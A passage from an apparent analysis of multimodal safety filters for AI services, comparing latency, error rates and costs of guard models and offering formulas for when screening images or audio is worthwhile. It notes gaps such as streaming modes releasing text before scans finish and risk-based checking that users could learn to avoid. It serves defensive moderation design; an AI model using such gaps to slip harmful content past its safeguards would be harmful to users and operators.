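| Text | 65 ms | 74 ms | 653 ms |
| Image | 107 ms | 120 ms | 738 ms |
| Audio | 105 ms | 321 ms | 701 ms |

Images and audio took about 40 milliseconds longer to screen than text, which few users would notice. Audio times varied much more, probably because the recordings differed in length. The explanation took far longer, but the verdict comes first, so nobody has to wait for the explanation.

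These times are for detecting one harm, probably sexism, judging by the number of items timed. Protect uses a separate add-on for each of its four categories (toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection), so an operator that wanted all four verdicts would have to run four checks, either at once on more hardware or one after another. The times also come from the vendor's own system and may not include the delay of connecting to a hosted service over the internet.

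Running checks at the same time as one another avoids much of the delay. Bedrock does this with all the policies an operator has chosen, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Running the checks alongside the model, as GPT-4o's voice mode allows, can avoid most of the remaining delay. Writer, which sells a business AI platform, explains that its parallel mode holds back the answer until the check finishes, so a slow check can still delay a fast model's answer.

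Parallel screening also means paying for some answers that nobody sees, which checking first avoids. AWS doesn't charge for the model if Guardrails blocks the request, but it does if Guardrails blocks the answer.

Developers who display answers as the model writes them face a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each piece of text before releasing it and a faster one that releases each piece at once and scans it in the background. In the faster mode, as with Anthropic's classifiers, some harmful text may reach the user before the scan finishes. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so an application that uses them to block answers can't also display text as the model writes it.

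### Accuracy claims

Vendors publish little about how accurate their image filters are. OpenAI's June 2026 document gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but only for text. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* repeats AWS's claim that Guardrails detects harmful multimodal content with "up to 88% accuracy". That figure could be for the best category or the best setting. Accuracy is also a poor measure when harmful images are rare, because if one image in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that passed everything would be 99.9% accurate.

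As with GuardReasoner-Omni, a good F1 can hide many wrong flags. Protect's F1 for detecting toxic content was 82.7% for text, 76.7% for audio and 89.3% for images, so images look like its strongest input. But the published scores and the sizes of the test sets imply these error rates:

| Input | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82% | 1.3% |
| Audio | 73% | 1.5% |
| Image | 91% | 26% |

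Protect wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless images. Its F1 for images is still high because two-thirds of the test images were toxic, leaving only 323 harmless ones that it could wrongly flag. Avinash and colleagues drew partly on a collection of hateful memes, so some of those images may have been harder to judge than ordinary photographs. They also had no images for testing prompt injection, because public examples were scarce.

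### Working out whether a check is worthwhile

An operator can weigh the harm that a check prevents against what it costs. Per request, the net benefit is

πrH − (1 − π)fB − c − d.

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the check's recall and f is its false positive rate. H is the value of preventing one harmful answer, and B is the loss from wrongly blocking one harmless request. c is the price of the check, and d is the loss from the delay. r should count only catches of requests the model would otherwise have answered, because catching a request it would have refused anyway prevents no harmful answer.

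Suppose a service gets a million requests with images each day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The vendors don't publish the error rates needed for this example, so it uses the ones Meta reported for Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024. Those error rates are probably too low, because the guard did much worse in later tests.

| Check | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
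|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (recall 0.623, false positive rate 0.052) | 623 | 51,948 | 1.2% |
| Answers (recall 0.916, false positive rate 0.016) | 916 | 15,984 | 5.4% |

The second row assumes that one answer in 1,000 is also harmful. A model that refuses most harmful requests would give harmful answers less often, so a smaller proportion of the flags on its answers would be correct.

If each wrong block costs the operator 10 cents in support messages and lost goodwill (an invented figure), wrong blocks on requests would cost about $5,195 a day. Checking the images would add $750 at AWS's price, for a total of $5,945, or $9.54 per harmful request caught. The check is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer is worth more than that. Checking answers of 1,500 characters along with their images would cost $1,050 at AWS's prices, plus about $1,598 for wrong blocks, or $2.89 per catch.

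Wrong blocks account for 87% of the cost of the request check. A free service with the same error rates would save an operator only the other 13%, so an operator should compare error rates before prices. The delay matters even less, because although a million checks a day at 107 milliseconds each add up to about 30 hours, each user's wait is too short to matter to them.

People can review flags before anything is blocked, but that is also expensive. At 30 seconds each, the 52,571 flags on requests would take 438 hours a day, or about 55 eight-hour shifts, and the 16,900 flags on answers would take about 18 shifts. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block, but few operators could afford to have a person review every flag.

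### Rarer and more serious harms

The rarer the harm, the more harmless items a check flags for each harmful one it catches, as with the hypothetical screen in the first section. The table shows this ratio for each check.

| Harmful share | Request check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 835 | 175 |

If price and delay are small enough to ignore, these numbers are also the break-even points for H/B, which is how many times worse a harmful answer is than a wrong block. If an operator considers a crude insult five times as bad as a wrong block, only the answer check is worth using, and only when one answer in 100 contains such an insult. For a harm 50 times as bad, the request check is worthwhile at a rate of 1 in 100, and the answer check is worthwhile down to 1 in 1,000. For a harm 1,000 times as bad, both checks are worthwhile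 in every row.

This is a reason to set a policy for each category instead of one for all images. An operator might block images flagged for the most serious harms and only log those flagged for insults. Bedrock lets operators choose a filter strength for each category, but the same strength applies to text and images within a guardrail. An operator who wants stricter filtering for images than for text would need a second guardrail for the images.

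The harm from a wrong block, B, varies between users. Someone whose holiday photo is wrongly blocked can try another, but a blind person who wants a medicine label read aloud may have no alternative. The operator can reduce B by explaining the block and offering a quick appeal, which may be easier than improving the classifier.

### Checking fewer images

Operators can also save money by giving most images a lighter check or none. The table compares three ways of doing this against a full check of the same million requests. It uses AWS's price and the error rates from the first example, and the other figures are invented.

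| Approach | Images fully checked | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Price of full checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000,000 | 623 | 51,948 | $750 |
| Check a random tenth | 100,000 | 62 | 5,195 | $75 |
| Cheap first stage | 100,850 | 592 | 5,195 or more | $76 |
| Check the riskiest fifth | 200,000 | 498 | 10,358 | $150 |

Random sampling is a poor way to block harm, since it reduces catches and false flags by the same proportion, but it works well for measuring π, the share of requests that are harmful, which the whole calculation depends on. If people carefully label 10,000 randomly chosen requests and find ten harmful ones, the true share is probably between about 0.05% and 0.18%. With 100,000 labels and 100 harmful requests, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. The guard's own flags can't replace those labels, because its false positive rate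 is 5.2%, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate would be as large as the harmful share itself.

The cheap first stage in the table passes 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones to the second stage. This avoids nearly 90% of the full checks but misses about 31 harmful requests that the second stage would have caught. Of the 51,948 false flags, 5,195 remain if the two stages' mistakes are independent, but all of them remain if the first stage also flags every harmless image that the second stage wrongly flags. Anthropic's probe is a first stage of this sort, though for text. A second stage adds delay only for the requests that reach it.

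OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends several ways to detect images of child sexual abuse, which an operator could run in stages. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images, and it still works if somebody has resized or compressed the file. It can't find new images, so OpenAI also recommends classifiers for those, with people reviewing the high-confidence or most serious cases.

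The last row assumes that the riskiest fifth of uploads contains four-fifths of the harmful ones. The operator might choose that fifth by selecting new accounts, previous violators or pictures containing a lot of text. Checking only these uploads reduces the number of harmless flags per catch from 83 to 21, but it misses 125 harmful uploads that checking everything would catch. That number could grow if people learned which uploads the operator doesn't check. New users would also get more than their share of mistaken blocks, even though most have done nothing wrong.

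### Skipping, restricting or screening a modality

It is sometimes reasonable not to screen a modality at all. For example, a company's staff might upload photographs of machinery to an internal assistant. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the harm is mild, a request check with Meta's error rates would interrupt staff 835 times for each harmful request it caught. The company would probably do better with a text filter on the answers and a log of who uploaded what. This argument fails if the few harmful requests could be catastrophic, or if the assistant can take actions that no one reviews. It also requires an estimate of the harmful share, and a lack of known problems doesn't provide one if nobody has looked at the images.

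Restricting a modality makes more sense when the harm is serious but the available screen covers only part of what the model accepts. An operator using Bedrock could accept only PNG and JPEG files under 4 MB, convert other formats before screening, and give the converted copy to both the filter and the model. It could turn off audio uploads until it can screen them, or allow them only from verified accounts. Vendors' prices don't reflect the burden these restrictions place on people who need the missing feature, such as those who find it hard to type.

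Screening everything is easiest to justify for a public service with anonymous users and a risk of severe harm. OpenAI's guidance lists image editing, livestreaming and private connections between users among the features that need stronger safeguards. A service that edits photographs of real people has good reason to check every input and every output image, even with 83 false flags for every correct one. If it also accepts sound or video, it will need its own guard model in addition to one of these four services.

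The operator will have to repeat the calculation whichever it chooses, because vendors update their models. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them. OpenAI warns that policies based on its model's scores may need recalibrating after an upgrade. The operator could check whether an update had changed the false positive rate, before users started to complain, by testing the service on a few thousand labelled images from its own traffic, including plenty of harmless ones.
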